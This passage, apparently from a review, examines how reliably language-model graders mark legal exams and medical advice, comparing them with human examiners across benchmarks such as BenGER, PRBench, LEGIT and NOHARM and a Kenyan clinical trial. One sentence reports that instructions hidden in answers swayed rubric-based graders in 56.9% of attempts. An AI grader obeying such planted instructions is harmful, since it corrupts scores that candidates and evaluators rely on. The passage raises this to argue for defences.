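The exam has two written parts. The first has 50 multiple-choice questions on procurement and civil law. In the second, candidates have two hours to write a judgment in a dispute they haven't seen before. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a much smaller open model from Poland. Human candidates relied on their own knowledge, while the models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings.

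The team tuned its search software on five past exams and then ran it once on the new questions. On the past exams, the most elaborate version worked best for all three models, and GPT-4.1 answered 88.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On the 2025 exam, GPT-4.1 scored 74% with that version and 84% with a simpler one the team tried afterwards. The gap is only five questions, but it shows that the setup that works best on old questions may not work best on new ones.

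The table gives the marks for the written judgment, with the committee's first and the model grader's second.

| Part of the mark | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic and wording of the ruling | 10 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
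| Language | 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

To pass, a judgment needs at least 50 points and no "cardinal" errors, which are serious enough to disqualify it outright. All three drafts contained such errors.

The committee and the grader agreed most on language and least on law. The committee wrote that GPT-4.1 had cited irrelevant rulings and raised a legal problem that the case didn't contain. It also wrote that Claude had cited nonexistent articles, and that Bielik had repeated provisions from the exam paper without interpreting them and dated its judgment before the appeal. The better drafts looked so professional that the committee at first took them for sound legal work.

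The grader, GPT-4o, had the committee's marking scheme and a 12-point answer key. According to the key, the buyer should have asked a bidder to complete an unfinished document, under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik instead applied Article 107(3), which restricts such additions. GPT-4o flagged this as a "minor discrepancy" and deducted 2 of the 30 points for legal provisions. The committee considered the same error a misunderstanding of the core issue. Some graders in Ghafouri's study of hospital agents made a similar mistake when they detected a false value and still rated the run safe.

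The grading prompt probably contributed. GPT-4o had to mark eight broad qualities, with no separate yes-or-no criteria and no rule about cardinal errors. The prompt also didn't include the statute, so GPT-4o couldn't look up whether a cited article existed. In a separate test on 101 appeals, GPT-4o averaged 97.7% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about procedure, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal. Many of those questions were easy, but the result suggests that GPT-4o was better at extracting facts from legal documents than at judging how much a legal error matters.

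This is a small study, with three drafts and one grader. The committee knew that the drafts came from AI, although its members said the drafts were too unlike human work for this to affect the marks. One of the reported errors is doubtful. For the same case, the comments criticise GPT-4.1 for naming several judges when one was required, and Claude for naming one when three were required, so either the committee or the paper made a mistake. Correcting it would barely narrow a gap of 51 to 77 points.

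### Newer models and how graders mark them

More recent models do much better on written law exams, at least when models do the grading. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on German exam cases that require a full written solution. On 581 published cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83% of the time, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 76%. On 15 newly written cases, each of the three passed at least 14. People working without AI, mostly law students, passed 52% of the time on the new cases.

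*GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 81 cases from a course that prepares students for the German state exam. The cases were kept private to limit the risk that models would train on them. Scores ranged from 4.81 to 76.42 out of 100. Neither test repeats the Polish exam, but the results make it likely that newer models would write better judgments than those of 2025.

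It is harder to say how much better, because model graders gave the marks in both tests. For BenGER, human reviewers checked the main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, on 45 solutions to the new cases: 15 written by people alone, 15 by people with AI help, and 15 by models. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing who had written it.

The grader's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. There was no sign of the inflation seen in the Polish study, since the grader's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' on a 100-point scale. But its individual marks were typically off by 10.8 points, or 2.7 on Germany's 18-point grade scale, where 4 is a pass. These errors ran in both directions, so shifting every mark by the same amount would not correct them.

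Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the grader could replace a human reviewer. To pass, its marks had to agree with the other reviewers' marks about as closely as the replaced reviewer's did. GPT-5.4-mini passed for three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but for none on solutions written by models. The five other graders they tried also did worse on model-written solutions. The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the three-in-five result runs from 15% to 95%. Still, the result on model-written solutions is the relevant one for comparing AI models, because such a comparison uses only model-written answers.

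### How far human examiners differ

Human examiners are an unreliable standard too. *SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a review of legal grading, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of the marks, measured as an intraclass correlation, was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German study, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 practice exams using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 18-point scale, and only 42% of marks were within one point of the exam's average.

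A grader looks better when compared with the average of many examiners than with any one of them, as with the settled labels in the medical tests. Legal studies differ in which comparison they use. Disagreement among examiners is especially hard to remove in law because courts and scholars disagree about what some rules mean.

### Why a rubric written for the task helps

Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the specific task raises agreement between model graders and people more than any other measure. In one set of German criminal-law exams, models without a sample solution or rubric gave marks almost unrelated to the human ones. In a later study, giving GPT-5 the examiner's points scheme helped more than giving it the sample solution, and giving it both helped most.

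| Exam | Agreement with neither | Agreement with both |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Public law | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The figures are quadratic weighted kappas, which penalize large differences between two marks more than small ones. The samples were small (71 take-home solutions and 16 mock exams), and the same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

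As in the medical tests, specific criteria reduce how much the grader has to know. Without a reference answer, model graders tend to agree with experts only on questions the models could have answered correctly themselves. A points scheme also sets how much each issue is worth, which a sample solution does not. This helps human graders too. In a comparison of two groups of them, the typical spread of marks was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one.

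One experiment suggests that rubrics can miss differences in quality that attorneys notice when they compare answers directly. A model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, so the right order was known. When practising attorneys compared the answers in pairs, their judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with that order. When they scored the answers with rubrics, the correlation was only 0.15. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' rankings better when it compared pairs (0.38) than when it used the rubric (0.20), though neither match was close.

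The artificial answers may exaggerate the problem because they were better or worse in every respect, which a reader notices quickly, whereas real answers often differ in which issues they cover. Also, nobody had validated the rubrics on graded answers. Nagl, who led the work on BenGER and is developing a rubric grader, still prefers rubrics for exams because a comparison of two answers doesn't explain a candidate's mark or give the candidate anything specific to contest. That is a good reason to use rubrics in exams, but it doesn't explain why the attorneys' rubric scores differed so much from their own judgments of quality.

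### Defensible alternatives and follow-on errors

Legal rubrics have two problems that rarely came up in the medical tests. In an invented exam case, a builder must finish a garage by 1 March or pay €100 per day of delay, unless extraordinary weather caused the delay. A signed amendment moves the deadline to 5 March. After two weeks of heavy snow, the builder finishes on 20 March. According to the sample solution, the builder owes €1,500 for 15 days because snow in winter isn't extraordinary.

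| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Argues that the snow does not excuse the delay | 4 |
| Identifies 5 March as the deadline | 2 |
| Calculates a payment of €1,500 | 4 |

One student argues carefully that two weeks of heavy snow was extraordinary for the region and that the builder therefore owes nothing. This is a defensible alternative, a different answer that a competent lawyer could support, but a grader that follows the rubric exactly gives it zero.

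If the first criterion were rewritten to reward a good argument for either side, the student would get 4 points out of 10, still losing 6 for skipping a calculation that the answer didn't need. Removing those 6 points from the total would make the score 4 out of 4, a perfect score for less work. Nagl points out that no automatic rule settles how to score an answer that skips the calculation, so the examiner has to decide.

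Another student follows the sample solution but overlooks the amendment, so they count from 1 March and get 19 days and €1,900. The €1,900 is a follow-on error because it is wrong only because of the first mistake. Under the rubric, the student still loses 2 points for the deadline and 4 for the payment. If the student had also multiplied 19 by 100 incorrectly, that would be a new error and could fairly lose them more points.

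Under German law, examiners may not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, though they may give it fewer points if the argument is weak. They also may not penalise the same mistake twice, but they can decide how much weight to give a follow-on error.

Nagl found no study that had tested a model grader on either problem. One likely reason is that researchers usually measure how well a grader's marks match human marks on a set of existing answers. Few of those answers may use unusual but defensible reasoning, and the marks don't show which ones do. A proper test would resemble the error injection in medical answers, except that some changes should not affect the score. Researchers could replace the sample solution's view of the snow with the opposite view, equally well argued, and see whether the mark fell. For follow-on errors, they could change the deadline and adjust the later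 calculation to match. An examiner would have to decide beforehand how many marks, if any, to deduct for each change.

The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. In BenGER, the grader and the reviewers disagreed mainly in two areas, one of which was answers that reached their result by a different route from the sample solution. In a study of Thai bar exams, three examiners sometimes interpreted the marking rules differently on points the rules didn't cover. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was also defensible. That study concerned readings of the marking rules, so it doesn't show how the models would mark an unusual answer, but it suggests that they may favour the most common view where several are legitimate.

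### Matching the experts on PRBench

Finance questions can also have several good answers. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both law and finance. For this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 criteria in total. They based the tasks on their own work or on questions from clients. The scoring follows HealthBench.

One finance task asks how a bank can meet its liquidity requirement during a market shock without being forced to sell assets. The requirement is a ratio:

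liquidity ratio = assets the bank can quickly turn into cash ÷ net cash outflows expected over 30 days of stress

A criterion that rewards stating this formula is easy to check and hard to dispute. Other criteria in the same rubric depend more on the author's preferences. One gives 10 points only if the response names all four steps that the bank should take after an early warning, but another treasurer might choose different steps. That criterion also bundles requirements, which PRBench's guidelines tell authors not to do.

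Independent experts reviewed the criteria and considered 93.9% of them valid. This is good evidence that most of the criteria are reasonable, but reviewing them one at a time is a poor way to find what a rubric omits. It is also easier to agree that a criterion is reasonable than to agree on whether an answer meets it. For 101 tasks, two experts and three models graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

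| Grader | Average kappa with an expert | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The comparison is fairer than many because it measures both people and models against individual experts. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the grader because it was cheaper. They pooled the results for law and finance, so their figures don't show whether the grader does better in one field than in the other.

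As with HealthBench, though, a grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still give wrong marks. When two experts dispute a yes-or-no criterion, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the grader's average agreement with the two is the same whether it is right on all such criteria or on none.

The average can also conceal errors on the criteria that experts don't dispute. Suppose two experts agree on 80 of 100 criteria. On the other 20, a grader matches one expert each time, which adds 10 percentage points to its average agreement with the two. To reach 80%, the experts' own level of agreement, it needs to match them on only 70 of the 80 undisputed criteria, so it can contradict both experts on the other 10. Those 10 verdicts are probably mistakes, although an individual expert might do no better. Researchers could report the grader's error rate on undisputed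 criteria separately, and ask a third expert to examine the disputed ones.

### When a similar legal concept earns credit

The results are less favourable to model graders when the experts agree closely. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a test built from about 24,000 Korean court judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, with both sides' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. In an insurance case, for example, the main issue might be whether the company must pay for a death. The issue below it would be whether the death was an accident, and the one below that whether the cause was external.

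The model being tested receives the facts and predicts the court's decision. The grader then checks whether the answer raises each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. The final decision is worth 5 of the 10 points, raising the issues is worth 2, and resolving them as the court did is worth 3.

Two groups of Korean lawyers marked answers to 44 of these cases, and the agreement between them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87. Agreement between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini graders was lower, at 0.62 to 0.74, and for a small version of Google's Gemma model it was 0.20. LEGIT probably makes agreement easier for lawyers because they only have to compare the answer with what the court decided, not judge whether the court was right.

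Lee and colleagues compared one Gemini grader's verdicts with the lawyers' and found that most of its errors came from grading too generously. It gave credit for legal concepts that resembled the right one but were different. For instance, a court might hold that a contract was void, meaning that it never had legal effect, while an answer calls it voidable, meaning that it stands until someone cancels it, and that difference can decide who owns a house. Larger models were sometimes more lenient than smaller ones from the same company, so a more capable grader doesn't necessarily fix this.

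This leniency also fits the Polish result, where GPT-4o treated the wrong paragraph of an article as a minor error. Naming the wrong concept in a criterion as well as the right one could help, for example "says that the contract is void, not merely voidable". But the person writing the criterion has to foresee the confusion, as with wrong doses in medical answers.

### Rankings, panels and checks on the grader

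Model graders are more dependable for ranking systems than for deciding whether a single answer is good enough. When five other models graded the BenGER solutions, each ranked the systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini had, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. A grader that gives every system 10 extra points doesn't change their order. Even in the Polish study, GPT-4o ranked Bielik last, as the committee did, although it reversed the order of the other two and would have passed all three.

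A grader can rank models much as experts do even when it disagrees with them on many individual criteria. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 649 Chinese legal questions, most of them from real users, using 12,337 criteria written by legal experts. Three experts checked the grader, Qwen3.6-27B, on 50 questions answered by six models. They agreed with it on 79.4% of individual criteria (a kappa of 0.589), but put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as it did. Errors on single criteria partly cancel when evaluators add up hundreds of them.

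Other model graders put about 99% of pairs in the same order as Qwen3.6-27B. That figure isn't directly comparable with the experts' 90%, because it covers 18 models, some so weak that any grader would rank them last. Chen and colleagues may also have made the rankings more stable by how they built the test. They used three Qwen models of different sizes to look for rubrics that failed to separate strong answers from weak ones, and removed questions they couldn't fix.

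Detailed criteria also make graders more consistent with one another. In LEGIT, Lee and colleagues had ten models grade the same answers twice, once issue by issue and once with a single score from 0 to 10. The models agreed more closely when they graded issue by issue, even though the prompt for the single score included the full judgment.

A panel of graders can improve on a single one. Zubaer and colleagues cite a comparison of 27 models on German law exams in which pooled marks agreed with examiners better than any single model did, by up to 0.15 in kappa. Their own panel takes the median of three graders' marks, so one unusually harsh or generous mark has little effect. In simple checks of the panel, the sample solutions scored 100, while solutions to the wrong case and copies of the facts scored 0. These checks would catch a grader that rewards any legal-sounding text, but not one that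 confuses two similar concepts.

As in the medical tests, taking the median doesn't remove errors that all the graders share. If all three treat "voidable" as equivalent to "void", the median score will reflect that mistake. In the Thai study, a panel of models agreed with itself more closely than the examiners agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that the models were right. For disputed legal questions, a panel might be more useful if it reported its disagreements instead of averaging them, so that an examiner could look at the answers on which the graders split.

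Rubrics make such reviews easier because they give a reason for each point. Nagl suggests that the grader also quote the passage that earned the credit, and that a program check that the passage appears in the answer. This would expose invented quotations, but it wouldn't show that the passage meets the criterion, since a student may state a rule only to reject it. Graders also need protection against manipulation. In one set of experiments, instructions hidden in an answer influenced rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts.

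The best current use of a model grader in exams may be as a second reader. In one study, GPT-5 marked 205 answers from four American law-school finals using the professors' rubrics, and its marks correlated with theirs at 0.78 to 0.93. The researchers reviewed the largest differences and found mistakes by the professors as well as by the model. Examiners could therefore improve their marks by rereading the answers where the model differs most from them, without letting it decide any marks. But they would need to form an opinion before seeing the model's mark, because people who see an earlier grade tend to move towards it.

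## Tests built from real clinical work

Experts who write test cases can only include problems they think of. Some researchers start from clinical work instead. NOHARM uses questions that doctors sent to specialists, and MedHELM starts from a list of the tasks clinicians do. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, researchers gave clinicians an AI assistant and tracked their patients' outcomes.

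### From referral to test case

At Stanford Health Care, a primary care doctor can send a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) began with 16,399 of these exchanges and kept 4,356 recent ones that had a reply. Three physicians read random samples from ten specialties and picked 149 cases with enough detail and clinical importance. To protect patients, they changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values. Specialists then reviewed each case, and a single rejection excluded it. The final test has ten cases per specialty, or 100 in all.

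The cases have many of the gaps and distracting details of real questions, but not all of them. In 61% of the cases, the specialists adjusted the recommendations or filled in missing information. HealthBench's physicians disagreed most when a user had left something out, so this editing probably makes the labels more consistent and the test a little less like real practice. NOHARM's physicians also chose the cases for their importance, so a model's failure rate on NOHARM can't be taken as its failure rate on Stanford's referrals in general.

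To build the rubrics, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on every case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Three physicians, most of them specialists, rated each option on a 9-point scale without seeing one another's ratings.

| Rating | If the answer recommends it | If the answer leaves it out | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
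| 9 | Correct | Severe error of omission | 24 |
| 8 | Correct | Moderate error of omission | 8 |
| 7 | Correct | Mild error of omission | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | No error | ⅓ |
| 3 | Mild error of commission | Correct | 1 |
| 2 | Moderate error of commission | Correct | 8 |
| 1 | Severe error of commission | Correct | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it counts as moderate. Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the options they considered appropriate or inappropriate, but their definition treats ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreeing with one another, even though these range from a mild omission to a severe one. On a stricter, more informative measure, 84% of options had at least two identical ratings and a third within one point.

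### Scoring an answer by the harm it could do

Model graders still do part of the work. Gemini 3 Flash lists the actions that an answer recommends and matches them to the options, and Gemini 3.5 Flash corrects the result. Neither has to decide whether an action is dangerous, because the physicians have already done that. On 1,410 labels, the graders' average kappa with individual physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians. (This is a weighted kappa, since an answer can address an option fully, partly or not at all.)

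The main score combines two measures:

precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all recommended actions that match an option

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate actions in the rubric

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In an invented case, a doctor asks about a 60-year-old man with unexplained iron deficiency. The rubric rates four options: arranging a colonoscopy (9), stopping his ibuprofen (8), starting iron tablets (7) and giving a blood transfusion (2). The first three have weights of 24, 8 and 1 in the recall calculation. One answer recommends the tablets and stopping ibuprofen. Its precision is 1, but its recall is (8 + 1) ÷ (24 + 8 + 1) = 0.27, so its F1 is 0.43. Without weights, its F1 would be 0.80. A further rule reduces the score to zero because leaving out the colonoscopy, which might find a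 cancer, is a severe error. GAPS has a similar rule for critical errors.

A second answer recommends all three appropriate actions and the transfusion. Its recall is 1, its precision is 33 ÷ 41 = 0.80, and its F1 is 0.89. If nobody had put the transfusion on the list, the same answer would score 1.00, since NOHARM ignores any recommendation that matches no option. Such gaps are less common in a long list than in a rubric with ten criteria. But the options came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and newer models may make mistakes that those models didn't suggest.

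Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stayed stable around those values, and no physician judged a severe error to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. The ranking also barely changes without the rule that sets scores to zero, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

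The latest version, from July 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error. Recommending nothing would have produced such an error in 37% of cases, so the worst system's error rate was only about a third lower than that of giving no advice.

In an earlier 2026 version with 28 language models, omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. A test that checks only for dangerous statements would miss nearly all of these. The figure may be somewhat inflated because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the grader can count an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. One such mistake on an option rated 9 creates a severe error and a score of zero but hardly affects kappa.

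The earlier version also compares NOHARM with six other benchmarks of medical knowledge, general reasoning and users' preferences. The table gives the median R², where R² is the share of variation in NOHARM results that another benchmark's scores account for.

| Models compared | NOHARM F1 | Severe-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Top half on the other benchmark | 0.20 | 0.09 |

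These values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.79 and −0.73 for all models, and 0.45 and −0.30 for the top half. Wu and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks do little to predict safety among the best models. That may be right, but correlations nearly always shrink when one keeps only the top half, because those models differ less. Chance also has more influence with so few models. The result is a good reason to measure safety directly, but weaker evidence that safety and general ability diverge among the best models.

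NOHARM also can't separate the best systems very well. Its 1,100 tasks consist of 100 cases and 1,000 variants of them, which change details that shouldn't affect the advice. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. Kaur's correction for related prompts reduces the 1,100 tasks to the equivalent of 116 to 183 independent ones. A severe-error rate of 5% then has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 percentage points, although comparing two systems on the same cases is somewhat more precise.

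Companies still advertise their rank. Doximity, which makes one of the clinical tools, announced that it had come first. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) adds that specialized systems "consistently outperformed" general-purpose ones. In another study, general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than the specialized tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to Dennstädt's article *Medicine* for the news site Heise. The two studies used different questions and models, so both results may be correct, but a hospital shouldn't choose a type of product based on either.

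### A list of tasks as a check on coverage

NOHARM covers one kind of work, advising a doctor about a patient. Clinicians also write notes, answer patients' messages, request insurance approval and assign billing codes. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that about 64% of evaluations of language models in healthcare covered only licensing exams and diagnosis, and 5% used real patient records.

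Bedi and colleagues drafted a taxonomy of 98 tasks, grouped into 21 subcategories and five categories. They asked 29 clinicians to sort the subcategories into categories, and the clinicians' choices matched the draft 96.7% of the time. This shows that the labels are clear, but not that the list is complete. The clinicians' 107 comments were more useful for finding gaps, and the final list has 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

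The team then assigned existing datasets to the subcategories. If a subcategory was empty, the team looked for another dataset or made one. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* describes an early stage with 31 datasets, 11 of them new. The 2025 version has 35 benchmarks. Of these, 17 already existed in usable form, and the team adapted five from other medical datasets and created 13, nearly all from electronic health records. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the version in *Nature Medicine*, keeps the 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

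Every subcategory now has at least one benchmark, which Bedi and colleagues call complete coverage. But fifteen subcategories have only one, and 35 benchmarks can't test 121 tasks in any depth. A taxonomy of tasks also doesn't list the ways a task can go wrong, so a benchmark on treatment advice would fill its subcategory even if none of its patients took warfarin. The method is good at exposing neglected kinds of work, but evaluators would need something like Farrow and colleagues' list of error types to find neglected kinds of failure.

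The results show why an average over medical tasks can mislead. The nine models scored between 0.74 and 0.85 on writing clinical notes but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. Bedi and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' strength in producing text. Part of it may also come from the scoring, since model graders score the free-text tasks while many of the other tasks require an exact match.

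### Comparing the jury with clinicians

MedHELM scores 13 of its 35 benchmarks by averaging the scores of a jury of three language models. Bedi and colleagues tested the jury against clinicians on 56 answers: 31 from ACI-Bench, where models write notes from recorded visits, and 25 from MEDIQA, where models answer health questions. They also tested two older methods, ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with a reference text, and BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. The table shows intraclass correlations.

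| Answers | Jury | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| ACI-Bench | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| MEDIQA | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The evidence is too thin to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury is a valid substitute for clinicians, which they base on the jury's 0.47 being higher than the clinicians' 0.43. The 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. BERTScore also scored above 0.43, though nobody would trust it to judge whether a treatment plan is safe. On the clinical notes, the jury did worse than a program that counts shared words.

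The comparison also leaves out differences in how generous raters are, because Bedi and colleagues first rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread. A jury could be far more generous than every clinician without lowering its measured agreement with them. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a proposal to have panels of models score medical harm, cites a study in which each model grader was consistent with itself, but the graders' absolute scores hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042).

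### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Clinical officers, who train for three years, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Those at Penda can use AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads the notes they type during a visit and shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, with advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, the visits took place in 15 clinics, and clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda, which supplied the tool, ran the study with OpenAI, which supplied the model, so both companies helped evaluate their own products.

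A more independent trial followed, funded by the Gates Foundation, although two of its investigators held stock options in Penda. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They assigned clinicians rather than patients because an officer who had used the tool might remember its advice when later treating patients without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

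The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and Kenyan family physicians reviewed the reported problems.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
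| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalized or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after the team adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favors the tool. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients had a clinician with the tool and 401 had one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. The confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a moderate benefit or none. Agweyu and colleagues estimated between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

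### Better notes, similar outcomes

The panel also read 2,000 sets of notes. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high. The tool let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so notes could improve more than care did. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the higher ratings as better decisions. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The earlier study's reductions in error may have the same weakness, to the extent that its reviewers relied on clinicians' notes.

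There are other reasons better decisions might not show up in outcomes. Only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure under ordinary care, and some of those failures had causes that no clinician could control. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of that rate, which would be a very large effect. The two-week follow-up was also short. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credits AI Consult with helping her find a baby's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says. A child who went home with such a defect might seem no worse two weeks later, and the trial would record no failure.

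### Advice that clinicians didn't follow

Written test cases usually measure the quality of an AI system's advice on the assumption that someone will act on it. The Penda trial also measured whether clinicians did. Its panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

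The panel judged the clinician's choice justified in 28.4% of cases. That suggests clinicians didn't follow a lot of good advice, but the reviewers worked from records. A clinician may have known, without writing it down, that a patient couldn't afford a test or had already had one elsewhere.

Penda had had trouble with uptake before. Its first decision-support system used fixed decision trees and couldn't handle the variety of patients who came in. An early assistant based on a language model gave useful feedback, but Penda still had to find a way to deliver it at the right moments without causing "alert fatigue", in which people start ignoring warnings because there are too many. The version in the trial checks notes automatically, so nobody has to remember to ask it.

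Experiments with written cases can show some of this if clinicians take part. Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians each write plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still well below the best models working alone. Those who used the chat typically sent a single message, and they often left important advice from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. The scoring may exaggerate the gap, since a busy physician is more likely than a chatbot to leave an obvious step unstated. The experiment also had no waiting room or patient, so it can't show how often physicians would open the chat during a working day.

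### What each method costs and leaves out

| | NOHARM | MedHELM | Penda trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Edited questions from doctors to specialists | 35 datasets, some from patient records | Consenting patients at 16 clinics |
| Role of model graders | Match answers to options that physicians rated | Score 13 of the 35 benchmarks | None in judging outcomes |
| Testing a new model | Rerun the test | Rerun the test, for about $800 to $1,800 in 2025 | Run a new trial |
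| Access for other researchers | Open dataset | 14 datasets private, 7 by approval | Full records withheld, anonymized notes and advice promised |

NOHARM needed 12,747 physician ratings, or about 212 hours of work at one minute each, but the same ratings can be reused for every later model. The Penda panel's judgments apply only to the version of AI Consult the panel reviewed. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and its results appeared in June 2026, when OpenAI had already moved free ChatGPT users to GPT-5.5 Instant. Agweyu and colleagues reasonably describe their result as a snapshot. The finding about uptake may hold for longer than the others, since a better model doesn't by itself make clinicians more willing to follow advice.

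Privacy restricts each method differently. Wu and colleagues could publish their cases because they had altered them. MedHELM's private datasets keep the original records and are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't check them for faults like those in HealthBench's criteria. At Penda, the system removed names and contact details before the notes reached GPT-4o.

Even a field trial doesn't include everyone. The Penda trial left out patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, and only 1.5% of those it analyzed were over 55. The 58-year-old on warfarin from the earlier example would have been unusual there for his age alone. Similarly, few of the real conversations with the chatbot Ash involved any risk.

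These studies are too small to rule out rare harms. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's serious adverse events to AI Consult, but by the rule of three, finding no such harm in 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 640 per million patients. Even if clinicians had used the tool in all 39,849 visits of the earlier study without causing such a harm, the upper limit would be about 75 per million visits. Both figures assume that reviewers can distinguish harms caused by the tool from those caused by the illness.

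Comparing the two groups avoids that assumption but needs far more patients. If the trial's rates of hospitalization or death, 0.30% and 0.37%, were the true rates, the standard formula gives about 116,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more after allowing for patients who share a clinician. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which more than 100,000 patients were needed, and they decided not to extend the trial.

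Physicians can't read 100,000 sets of notes closely, so a larger trial might use a model grader to choose which visits they review. AI Consult already works somewhat like a grader, since it checks a clinician's notes and flags the ones that look dangerous. The panel reviewed its advice only for red alerts, so the review measured how often those warnings were sound, but not how often the tool showed green when the clinician had made a serious mistake. To find that out, physicians would also have to review a random sample of the visits it passed.

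## Correcting scores for the grader's errors

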